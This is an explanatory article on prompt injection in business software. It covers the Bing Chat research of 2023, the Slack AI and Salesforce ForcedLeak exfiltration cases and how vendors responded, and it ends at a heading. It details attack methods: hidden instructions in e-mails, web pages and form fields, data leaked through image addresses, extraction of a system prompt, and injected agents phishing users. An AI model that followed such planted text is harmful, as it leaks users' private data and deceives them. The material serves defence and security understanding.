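# Prompt injection in business software: how vendors have responded, and the case for slowing LLM integrations

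## How prompt injection works in software that uses language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it. Software companies use LLMs to answer questions, summarise documents and choose actions, and since 2023 they have connected them to e-mail, shared files, customer records, source code and web browsers. An LLM integration is a product feature that gives an LLM access to a company's data, tools or outside content. If the LLM can also act through tools over several steps, for instance by sending e-mail or running commands, the system is usually called an agent.

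Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in the material that an LLM processes, and the LLM follows it as an instruction. The security organisation OWASP notes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that the text need not be visible to people, as long as the software passes it to the model. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications. At a trade conference in 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel still called it an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Use of generative AI has grown despite this. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% reported that employees used it in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

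### An inbox summary, step by step

Suppose an employee has an assistant built into her company's mail and document system. It can search her mailbox and the files she has permission to open, and it shows its answers in a window that displays images. An outsider sends her an email containing an instruction meant for the assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The steps below follow the general pattern described in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025).

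| Step | What happens | Who supplied the text | Whose privileges the step uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product loads its standing instructions, the "system prompt" | The vendor | The product's own |
| 2 | The employee asks for a summary of her inbox | The employee | The employee's |
| 3 | The assistant fetches her messages and adds them to the prompt | Everyone who wrote to her, including the attacker | The employee's right to read her mail |
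| 4 | The LLM follows the planted instruction and issues a search for contract files | The attacker, by way of the LLM | The employee's right to search company files |
| 5 | The search returns passages, which the software adds to the prompt | The colleagues who wrote the files | The employee's right to read those files |
| 6 | The LLM writes the summary and adds an image whose web address contains the contract details | The LLM, following the attacker's instruction | The assistant's right to display content to her |
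| 7 | Her browser requests the image, and the attacker's server receives the address | The LLM wrote the address | The employee's browser and network connection |

None of the privileges in the last column are the attacker's own. The attacker only needed to be able to send an e-mail, and every access check passed because the employee is allowed to read those files.

The last two steps work because a web address can carry data. When a browser requests a page or an image, it sends the whole address to the server, and servers commonly log it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Anything the LLM has written into the address therefore ends up in the attacker's logs. The browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears on the screen. A link normally needs a click, but chat programs such as Slack and Telegram often fetch a preview automatically,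 and the security company PromptArmor points out that the preview sends the same kind of request. An agent with suitable tools can instead post the data somewhere public.

Prompt injection is not guaranteed to work, because an LLM can respond differently to the same input. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI published an e-mail attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The message read like a routine follow-up about staff records and contained no obvious command to ignore earlier instructions. It worked in 50% of tests when the user asked for detailed research on the day's e-mails, and an attacker can resend a failed e-mail with almost no effort. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a real counterpart of the inbox example in a Microsoft product, where an e-mail caused an automatically loaded image to send data out without the victim clicking on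 anything.

### One sequence of tokens

Step 4 is strange because it seems preventable. The software can identify the e-mail as external, and products do try telling the LLM not to follow instructions in it.

An LLM processes tokens, which are short units of text such as words or parts of words. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes a conversation with an LLM as one growing document to which the user, the LLM and tools each add text. The system prompt, the employee's request and the outsider's e-mail all become part of this document. Developers mark the parts with role tags, such as "system", "user" or "tool", and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, so they label the text without isolating it.

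*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text outweighed its role label in the four models tested. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took text that real users had written in 200 conversations and tagged it as tool output. The classifier still gave user text a probability of 76 to 88%, and tool output never passed 20%.

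This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file. The success rate rose from 2% among attempts whose planted command registered least as user text to 70% among those where it registered most.

The same paper also contains evidence that training does help. In a separate test, plain injected commands succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns, which would explain why models that do very well on standard tests still fail against people who keep rewording their attacks. Their internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

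### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, and takes its name from it. SQL is the language in which software sends commands to a database, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL where a name should go, the database runs it. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with the first use of the term on 13 May 2022. Willison's post that September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), compared the two attacks in detail.

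SQL injection has a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The program sends the visitor's input separately from the template. Only the template determines the command, so the database treats the input supplied for the question mark as a value to compare with the stored names, even if it is spelled exactly like a command.

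In 2022, Willison hoped LLMs would get the same separation, with one slot for the instruction and others for data. One of OpenAI's models at the time already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but injections placed in the input still worked. In April 2023, he added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture. Separate slots in the programming interface don't help if the model receives their contents as one sequence.

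A database engine has different operations for commands and for values, so the two can be kept separate. But an LLM only ever predicts the next token, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Detecting attacks, training models to prefer some instructions, and marking which text is data all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. This is a judgement about present models, not a proof, and Ye and colleagues treat cleanly separating roles inside a model as an open research problem.

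There is another difference that better engineering may not remove. The database can look up a name without interpreting it, but a useful summary depends on what the e-mails mean, including the requests in them ("please send the contract by Friday"). Microsoft observes that the whole reason for putting text into an LLM's input is to influence its output. The attacker's sentence is part of the same input as the sentences the employee wanted summarised.

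### Direct and indirect injection, and ordinary bugs

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in content that the LLM later processes for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. The attacker plants an instruction, waits for the software to retrieve it, and uses the software's connections to report back or to act. The hiding places listed in the paper include web pages that a search will find, e-mails, code repositories, and text that a victim copies and pastes without reading closely.

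For a business, direct and indirect attacks differ mostly in the access they give the attacker. Someone who manipulates a chatbot from their own account can usually reach only what that account could already reach, while an indirect attack uses the victim's access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, by which he means persuading a model to say something embarrassing, and then dismiss it as the model maker's problem.

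Injection also differs from the conventional software flaws that it can trigger. In the inbox example, the assistant's window displays an image from any address that appears in an answer, which is a familiar kind of display bug that ordinary code can fix. The security company Checkmarx calls it markdown injection, after the formatting language that chat products use, and reported it in both Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini. An agent that can run commands allows a more serious flaw, since an injection may end with the attacker's commands running under the user's permissions. Fixing the display or confining the commands does not change the LLM's tendency to follow planted text, which an attacker could still exploit by another route.

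### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

People could misuse a program's privileges before LLMs existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

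According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory licence, and no way to specify which one to use. He proposed using a "capability", an object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then have written the debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied one for that file.

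The inbox assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The file system cannot distinguish the search at step 4 from one the employee had asked for. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, because a programmer can repair a compiler by stating which authority each operation uses, but nobody can reliably do that for the output of an LLM. He recommends that an LLM's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the assistant could not open contract files after reading an outsider's e-mail, which would prevent this attack but make the assistant much less useful.

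Willison gave buyers and users a simpler test, which is to check whether an agent has what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outside. The inbox assistant has all three, because it can read company files, it processes incoming mail, and it can send data out through images. Removing any one of these would prevent this particular theft.

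Companies can easily create this combination by accident because they connect tools one at a time. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a company that copied support tickets from the public into Jira, its internal task tracker. An attacker filed a ticket containing an instruction. When an employee used an LLM to look through the tickets, the LLM followed the instruction, searching for access credentials and writing them in a comment that the public could see.

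The trifecta concerns data theft, but prompt injection can cause other harms. Help Net Security reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Such an attack does not need a way to send data out. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel warned that researchers had already demonstrated attacks with only two of the three properties present. He finds the trifecta and Meta's related "Rule of Two" helpful for limiting damage but considers neither a complete defence.

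### Five kinds of vendor response

A vendor that receives a report of such an attack can intervene at several points in the chain or do nothing. Responses since 2023 fall into five kinds, and vendors often combine them.

The first response is to close one attack path. Willison found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected by mid-2025, usually by blocking the route by which data escaped. But response times varied. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported the same image flaw to Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft blocked the images in May, and OpenAI took its first measures in December. By January 2026, OpenAI let its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web index had already recorded it, since such an address is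 unlikely to contain a user's secrets. An agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice of permitted addresses, and Rehberger notes that OpenAI does not claim the measure stops injection itself.

Vendors also add guardrails, meaning filters, classifiers or training that make the LLM less likely to follow planted instructions. Microsoft sells a classifier named Prompt Shields and marks outside text with a technique called Spotlighting. Microsoft describes both as probabilistic, unlike deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces whatever the LLM produces. Filters have particular trouble with well-written attacks. OpenAI compares spotting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

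Vendors decline some prompt injection reports as expected behaviour. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. This is reasonable, because every e-mail influences a summary of the inbox. But much then depends on how the vendor judges what the user intended and whether a misleading answer counts as a security impact.

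In other cases, the vendor leaves it to the customer to set up the protection. Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot can label sensitive files and set rules that keep the assistant from summarising them. This protection is deterministic, but it covers only labelled files. Customers who connect tools from different vendors are responsible for even more, since no single vendor sees the combination.

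Finally, a vendor can restrict or delay the feature by removing an ability, requiring approval, shipping it switched off, or holding it back. In Microsoft's example, Copilot in Outlook drafts a message that the user must approve and send. Restricting or delaying a feature makes the product less convenient, and a vendor with competitors has reasons to avoid doing so. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every other precaution, David C suggests that its developers ask whether the task suits an LLM at all.

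## Bing Chat and the first call to hold back, 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. Two students soon extracted its hidden instructions. Kevin Liu asked it to disregard them and show the text above the conversation, and Marvin von Hagen got the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer, according to *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*. These were direct injections, and they revealed little of value. In a stranger incident, Bing Chat was later asked to look up a user who had published a critical post about it. It found the post, and its replies turned hostile. The web page had changed the assistant's behavior even though nobody had planted an instruction in it.

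In the middle of that month, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the German security company sequire technology brought CISPA, an information security research centre, a hypothesis that they suspected was true: an outsider could take over software of this kind through the material it retrieves. The group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week, as Koltermann (2023) recounts in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*.

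### From a mock application to Bing

For the first version of *More than you've asked for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a chat application around text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read an address book and send e-mail. Each tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real system. This version did not test Bing Chat, which the researchers could not yet use in Germany.

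In one demonstration, a user asked about Albert Einstein and the application fetched a copy of his Wikipedia article containing an invisible comment. The comment made the model search for a keyword, which returned a second, longer set of instructions. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or under 2%. The model then answered in a pirate accent, which the researchers used as a harmless sign that the injection had worked. In other tests, an e-mail made the application forward that e-mail to every contact, and a planted note restored the injection after the researchers had reset the conversation.

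Greshake and colleagues also tried two real products. Text in one open file changed what the coding assistant GitHub Copilot suggested in another, and ChatGPT followed an instruction in the middle of a pasted article. But the results were uneven. The model often lost track of the attacker's goal and was bad at persuading users to give their names, and the Copilot attack was much less effective in larger programs. They wrote that they could not verify whether current products were vulnerable to indirect injection.

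Within about a week of releasing the paper, the group got access to Bing Chat, Greshake told a reporter for Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Microsoft's Edge browser had an optional sidebar that passed content from the open web page to the chatbot. The researchers put instructions on a page in size-zero type. When a user with that page open started chatting, Bing asked for personal details such as a name, an e-mail address or a credit card number, even if the user hadn't asked about the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called feeding chatbots arbitrary untrusted text "a huge recipe for trouble".

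The May 2023 revision of *Not what you've signed up for* adds a long series of Bing tests. In one, Greshake and colleagues instructed the model only to get the user's name without raising suspicion and to offer a link containing that name. When the researcher playing the user mentioned being a journalist, Bing asked whether he wrote under a pen name. It later used his answers to make the link attractive. Other injections made Bing advertise a fake gift card, deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or avoid *The New York Times* as a source. Bing claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an article about its Twitter verification badge, which did not support the claim.

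The tests exposed a gap in Bing's existing filter. Bing ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same text got through when it came from a web page, apparently because the filter checked only the user's messages and Bing's answers.

The researchers measured no success rates, although they report that their injections often worked on the first attempt. They used local files in the sidebar to avoid planting attacks where real users might find them. Their second mock application, built on GPT-4, was also an easier target than it might seem, because the software passed the planted e-mail to the model labelled as a system message, as if the developer had written it. The application's standing instructions to avoid prompt injections did not help. A product that labelled the e-mail correctly could have resisted the attack better.

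MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* describes a small test on the public web that supports the Bing results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line in white text to his online biography asking Bing to mention cows. The system later generated a biography saying he had won no awards for his work with cows.

Sahar Abdelnabi of CISPA said in The CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that prompt injection attacks worked much better on the GPT-4 model in Bing than on the older model. She added that e-mail assistants had seemed like science fiction when the group wrote its paper, but companies were offering them six weeks later. In the revised paper, Greshake and colleagues conclude that the "AI-integration race" lacked adequate guardrails and safety evaluations.

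### What Greshake asked for

On 21 March 2023, Greshake published *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay under his own name. He wrote that nobody could deploy the current LLMs safely, because nobody knew how to mitigate injections. He wanted to keep companies from building LLMs into everything before robust mitigations existed.

His request was narrower than a ban. His objection covered "the current crop of models", and he did not consider the technology dead. His reason for acting early was that very few people depended on LLMs yet, which he said would soon change. Removing a feature is harder once customers have organised their work around it. But he did not say what would count as a robust mitigation, who would judge it, or whether a low-risk integration could go ahead in the meantime, so even a company that agreed with him would not have known when it could ship.

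The group's joint statements were milder. The February paper called for an urgent evaluation of existing mitigations, and the May version referred to promoting safe and responsible deployment. Abdelnabi came closest to Greshake's position. She told The CyberWire that the race to integrate LLMs into everything could do a lot of harm, and that "we really need to stop and ask ourselves" whether the community was ready.

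One of the essay's examples shows how hard it is to separate instructions from information. After Bing read the Vice article about the attack, it started to imitate the behaviour the article described. Greshake presents this as a case without any injection on the page, but Vice had quoted part of the planted text. A human reader would understand that the journalist was only quoting an order, but for Bing the quotation may have worked as an injection.

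### Rice's theorem and the perfect filter

Greshake argues that vendors cannot build a filter that detects and removes every injection. LLMs, he says, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the natural language they process works as a programming language. On this view, a text is a kind of program, and deciding whether it is malicious requires working out what the program will do. According to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program.

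The reason is fairly simple. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever leak a certain file. Take any calculation *Q* that does not touch the file, and write this program:

`run Q; when Q finishes, leak the file`

The program leaks the file if and only if *Q* finishes. The detector would therefore reveal, for every possible *Q*, whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

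Greshake gives the example of an encrypted passage. The danger depends on whether the LLM that receives it can decrypt it, which a filter without the key cannot be used to check. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who compared retrieving documents for an LLM to downloading unsigned code from the internet and running it with full privileges.

The theorem does not fully support the essay's argument. It concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, whereas a deployed LLM has a limited input and stops after a limited number of tokens. In principle, a company could also run the LLM on a suspicious text with its tools disconnected and see what it tries to do. Greshake allows for this, since he says only that a filter cannot always succeed without simulating the computation. In practice, this test would be costly, and the LLM may respond differently the second time.

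A filter also doesn't have to be right about every text. It can reject anything it can't interpret, including every encrypted passage, though it will sometimes block harmless material. The theorem rules out a detector that never misses an attack and never blocks harmless text, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks an imperfect filter would stop.

Greshake anticipates part of this, conceding that undecidability has not prevented progress elsewhere because researchers mostly deal with the programs that people actually write. He replies that an attacker will choose the cases a filter handles worst. That is a good reason not to judge a filter by its average performance, but how hard the bad cases are to find remains an empirical question.

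Most importantly for a business, Rice's theorem does not limit what ordinary code can forbid. Software that refuses to load images from unknown servers doesn't need to determine whether the text requesting an image was malicious. The theorem applies to conventional programs too, and companies run those safely enough every day using permissions and isolation. So the argument gives a company good reason not to rely on a filter alone to protect its data from an outsider's text. It supports a general halt only if products also lacked other protections. Bing Chat lacked at least one in March 2023, since it would load an image from any server.

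In March, Greshake called it unclear whether useful models could be made robust. By August, he, Endres and colleagues had taken a harder line, stating in *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, that "there can be no mitigation". The slides also list sandboxing and securing the connected programs as possible approaches, so the group probably meant that the model itself cannot be fixed but the damage can still be limited.

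### A second LLM, and labels for who is speaking

Greshake's essay rejects two further remedies. One is a supervisor, a second LLM that inspects the input for attacks. He argues that a weak supervisor will miss the injection, while one strong enough to understand it may obey it and pass on another malicious text.

This is a weakness, but the second half of the dilemma depends on the supervisor's design. A supervisor that has no tools and can answer only "allow" or "block" cannot pass on any text, so the worst it can do is give the wrong answer. An attacker would then have to write something that fools the supervisor and still works on the main model, which should make attacks harder but would not guarantee protection. Greshake and colleagues think a supervisor that doesn't read the retrieved material might catch some scams but would probably miss disinformation, because detecting a false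 summary requires reading the source.

The other remedy was ChatML, a format for role tags that OpenAI published at the beginning of March 2023. OpenAI wrote that the tags offered a chance to mitigate injections and "eventually solve" them. Greshake took this as an admission that OpenAI had not solved them yet. He assumed that Bing already used the format, though he couldn't confirm it, and one of his attacks worked by imitating such tags inside a web page. He doubted that even models trained with the tags from the start would be fully robust. Ye and colleagues later found that a text's style can outweigh its tag, which is consistent with his doubt.

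He had more hope for methods that look inside the model for unusual patterns while it processes a text, but he said nobody knew whether they would work against a determined attacker.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI did

The researchers informed Microsoft, OpenAI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security once they saw that the attacks worked on Bing, according to their Black Hat slides. By then the first paper was already public. This departs from coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Greshake and colleagues justify publishing their attacks by arguing that a clear-cut defence was unlikely to appear soon and that users needed to know the risk. They also say it is a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could manipulate LLMs.

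Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. The second point was fair, since a preview exposes fewer people and outside researchers found this flaw before the general release. Microsoft also stopped Bing from reading pages on github.io, which hosted the demonstration. Greshake noted that the page still worked if a user downloaded it and opened it locally.

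Blocking web addresses had the same weakness in May. WIRED reported that the maker of another demonstration site found his injection had stopped working, but it worked again when he pasted it into a Word document on Microsoft's own cloud service. A Microsoft spokeswoman said the company was blocking suspicious websites and improving the filters that check prompts before they reach the model. The prompt no longer worked when WIRED tried it shortly before publication.

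Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review in April that there was "no silver bullet at this point" for prompt injection. He did not comment on whether his team had found indirect injections before Bing Chat launched.

Microsoft made a more durable repair to the image flaw that Rehberger had found. In Bing Chat, a comment or advertisement on a page was enough to leak other data from that page. He reported this on 8 April, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. (His 2026 account gives May as the date.) As far as he could tell from outside, the browser now loaded images only from a few Bing addresses. This control is deterministic, but it doesn't prevent false answers or stop users from being talked into clicking links.

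OpenAI was slower. It did not respond to Vice in March, and its spokespeople declined to tell MIT Technology Review how it was addressing these flaws. Rehberger reported the image leak in ChatGPT on 9 April, and OpenAI classified it as "won't fix", as he writes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fixed the flaw he reported to it.

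OpenAI introduced a first mitigation in December. A day earlier, Rehberger had demonstrated the leak live with a consenting victim, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Willison (2023), in a link post of the same title, found the design odd. ChatGPT now checked with an OpenAI service whether each image was safe to show, while Microsoft allowed a short list of addresses. Rehberger considered the mitigation an imperfect step in the right direction.

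OpenAI and Microsoft kept connecting LLMs to other software and services. In late March, days after Greshake's essay, OpenAI announced that developers could integrate ChatGPT into products that browse and interact with the internet. Startups were already using this to build assistants that book flights and put meetings in calendars. Microsoft had presented Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and e-mail, and Security Copilot. Greshake and colleagues could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the add-ons that link it to other services, because they had no access to them. By August, their Black Hat slides covered attacks on ChatGPT's plugins and its browsing feature.

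The safeguards the two companies described in these months were mostly prompt filters, lists of blocked sites, role labels, and training on known jailbreaks. In a CISPA statement of 16 August, Koltermann wrote that the vendors had not yet been able to fix the vulnerabilities fully because the flaws were so complex. By then, Germany's security office had advised companies to assess this risk before integrating an LLM.

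### Which predictions came true

Later findings supported many of Greshake's predictions in his essay about what attackers would be able to do. He had warned that an assistant could leak private data through the links it shows. Image addresses turned out to work even better, since they need no click. He and PromptArmor found such a leak in Writer.com, a writing platform for businesses. Willison describes how hidden text on a web page could make it send out passages from a customer's private documents.

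He had also expected injections to survive in an assistant's memory. In the mock application of February 2023, they did so through a simple note-keeping tool that the researchers wrote themselves. Rehberger later showed that a document, an image or a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT and that these affected future conversations, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*.

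His warning about search also held up. In December 2024, *The Guardian* found that invisible text on a page could make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product positively despite negative reviews, according to Wikipedia. He had also named Microsoft's Outlook integration as a likely target. By August 2024, Microsoft had fixed a chain of flaws that let a planted document make Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's e-mail and prepare it for theft, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024).

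He was right that coding assistants would be a target, but less right about the method. He expected attackers to use documentation to slip vulnerabilities into suggested code. The flaw that Willison (2024) discusses in *GitHub Copilot Chat* was instead another image leak, in which text in a code file could make the assistant send out private data. GitHub fixed it by refusing images from untrusted addresses.

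All of these cases came from researchers or journalists. They confirm Greshake's claim that the attacks were possible in commercial products, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals used the attacks or how much damage a delay would have prevented. The evidence for his most alarming scenario, an e-mail that spreads from one assistant to the next, was also weaker in 2023, because his group had shown it only in a mock application with prepared messages.

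He was mostly wrong about how the vendors would react. In March 2023, he told Vice that Bing would probably become less useful, because Microsoft would have to restrict it until basic research offered stronger guarantees. Microsoft did restrict which sites Bing could read and which images it could load, but it kept the page-reading feature, and both companies later gave their assistants access to more data and tools.

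## Slack, Salesforce and ServiceNow: how business software vendors answered reports

Bing Chat read the open web, where anyone can write. On the platforms where companies keep their own messages, sales records and support tickets, employees write most of the content and administrators decide who can open it. But members of the public fill in a company's web forms, and a junior employee can file a ticket that an administrator will later process. Between August 2024 and November 2025, security companies showed that in three such products, text from someone with little or no access could steer an assistant working for someone with much more. The security companies all sell protection against such attacks and gain from alarming customers, but each vendor either confirmed the behaviour or changed its product.

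### Slack AI: "intended behavior", then a patch

Slack is a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. Slack AI, an add-on, answered employees' questions about the messages in their company's workspace. It searched the employee's private channels and the public channels, including those the employee had never joined.

Untrusted text could enter Slack AI through any public channel. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer stores an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an ordinary account in the same workspace but cannot open that channel. They create a public channel, also with no other members, and post an instruction there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages. Slack AI responds with a fake error notice and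 a link for logging in again, with the key in the link's address. If the developer clicks the link, the key is recorded in the attacker's server logs.

As in the inbox example at the start, every access check passed. The attack was narrower, since it needed both an account in the workspace and a click. But it was hard to trace, because the answer cited only the developer's channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In another test, which produced a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

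PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. On the same day, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well as messages. An attacker might then not need an account, because an employee could download a PDF with hidden text and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this attack, but considered it "highly likely" to work.

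Slack asked for more information on 15 August and asked another question the next day. PromptArmor sent more videos and said it intended to publish. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It wrote that the information requested in the first video was in a public channel, that every member of a workspace can search public channels, and that this is "intended behavior."

Slack's reply described the search function correctly but did not address PromptArmor's complaint that a stranger's public message could change what the assistant did with a private one. The video may have caused some of the confusion, if it did show a query for public information. PromptArmor praised Slack's team for answering promptly and attributed the misunderstanding to how new prompt injection was.

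PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August without waiting for a fix, six days after its report to Slack, which is very fast for a coordinated disclosure. It argued that administrators could already stop Slack AI from reading files but had no reason to unless someone told them about the risk. Slack deployed a patch the same day, one day after it had found the evidence insufficient.

Slack (2024) said in its statement of 21 August that "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the workspace could phish other users for certain data. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement did not explain what the patch changed, so it left customers unable to tell whether Slack had blocked the links, altered the search or added a filter. It also did not address the question about files, which was why PromptArmor had hurried. Slack's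 documentation promised "an intuitive and secure AI experience", according to Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection*.

### Agentforce: a $5 domain

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's customers and prospective customers and its dealings with them. Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work with these records. Many companies use Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns each submission of a form on a public website into a new record, or "lead", in the CRM. Anyone who visits the website can fill in the form.

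The security company Noma named its attack on this combination ForcedLeak. Its report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, describes how the researchers looked for a form field long enough to hold an instruction. The name, company and e-mail fields took 40 or 80 characters, but the description field took 42,000. An instruction placed there stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to check the lead and reply to its questions. The agent then looked up other leads' e-mail addresses and added an image to its answer with those addresses in the image's URL. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

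Salesforce had a deterministic control against this kind of data leak. Its Content Security Policy let the browser load a page's images only from listed servers. But one domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Because the domain was still listed, the browser applied the policy correctly and sent the data to Noma's server.

The Salesforce case weakens the simple advice to replace guardrails with hard rules. The rule worked as written, but nobody at Salesforce kept its list of allowed domains current. The policy that Noma published also permitted images from every subdomain of amazonaws.com and cloudinary.com, where outside customers host their own files. Salesforce needed to recover the expired domain, but an attacker might have found a substitute elsewhere on the list.

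Noma also criticised the agent for answering a question about mixing colours, which it took as a sign that the agent's scope was too wide. This seems a lesser fault, because the attack asked for sales data, and an agent confined to sales would have had access to that too.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July but gave no date for a fix, because its security team does not provide them. Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September, enforced a "Trusted URLs" list for its agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September, 59 days after its report. The flaw's CVSS score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

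Under the new rule, an agent cannot produce or call an external address unless the customer's administrator has put its domain on the list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the change was mandatory and that administrators had to add every domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce accepted some broken features in exchange for a safe default. Customers are now responsible for the quality of their own lists. PromptArmor advises administrators to add addresses one by one, avoid entries that cover whole hosting services, and forbid images from any domain that does not need to supply them.

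PromptArmor also recommends a setting that replaces sensitive data with placeholders before the prompt goes to the LLM. An LLM cannot leak a value it never received, whatever instructions it follows, but an agent that needs the real value will be somewhat less useful.

### Confirmations, and what Salesforce had written about the risk

In the weeks between Noma's report and the new rule, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before its agents took certain actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that the requirement applied to updating a customer's contact details from 14 August 2025, and to eight further actions from 25 August, including cancelling an order, opening a support case and resetting a password. Salesforce gave prompt injection as the reason and warned customers that agents would ask for confirmation more often. It recommended the same setting for actions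 that customers had built themselves, but did not require it.

Salesforce called these measures proactive, and they may be unrelated to Noma's report, which came out a few weeks earlier. The advisories do not mention ForcedLeak, and confirming a password reset would not have stopped an image from loading.

Salesforce almost certainly knew of the danger, because its announcement for a white paper on LLM risks warned that a malicious insertion could make an LLM act as a "confused deputy" for an attacker. The announcement quotes a senior director of information security describing trust as "our number one value", the same phrase that Slack had used. The defences it listed against prompt injection were machine-learning detection, lists of forbidden inputs, and instructions telling the model to resist. These are all guardrails, whereas Salesforce eventually responded to ForcedLeak with a deterministic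 limit on where an agent's output could go.

### PipeLeak: the same form in April 2026

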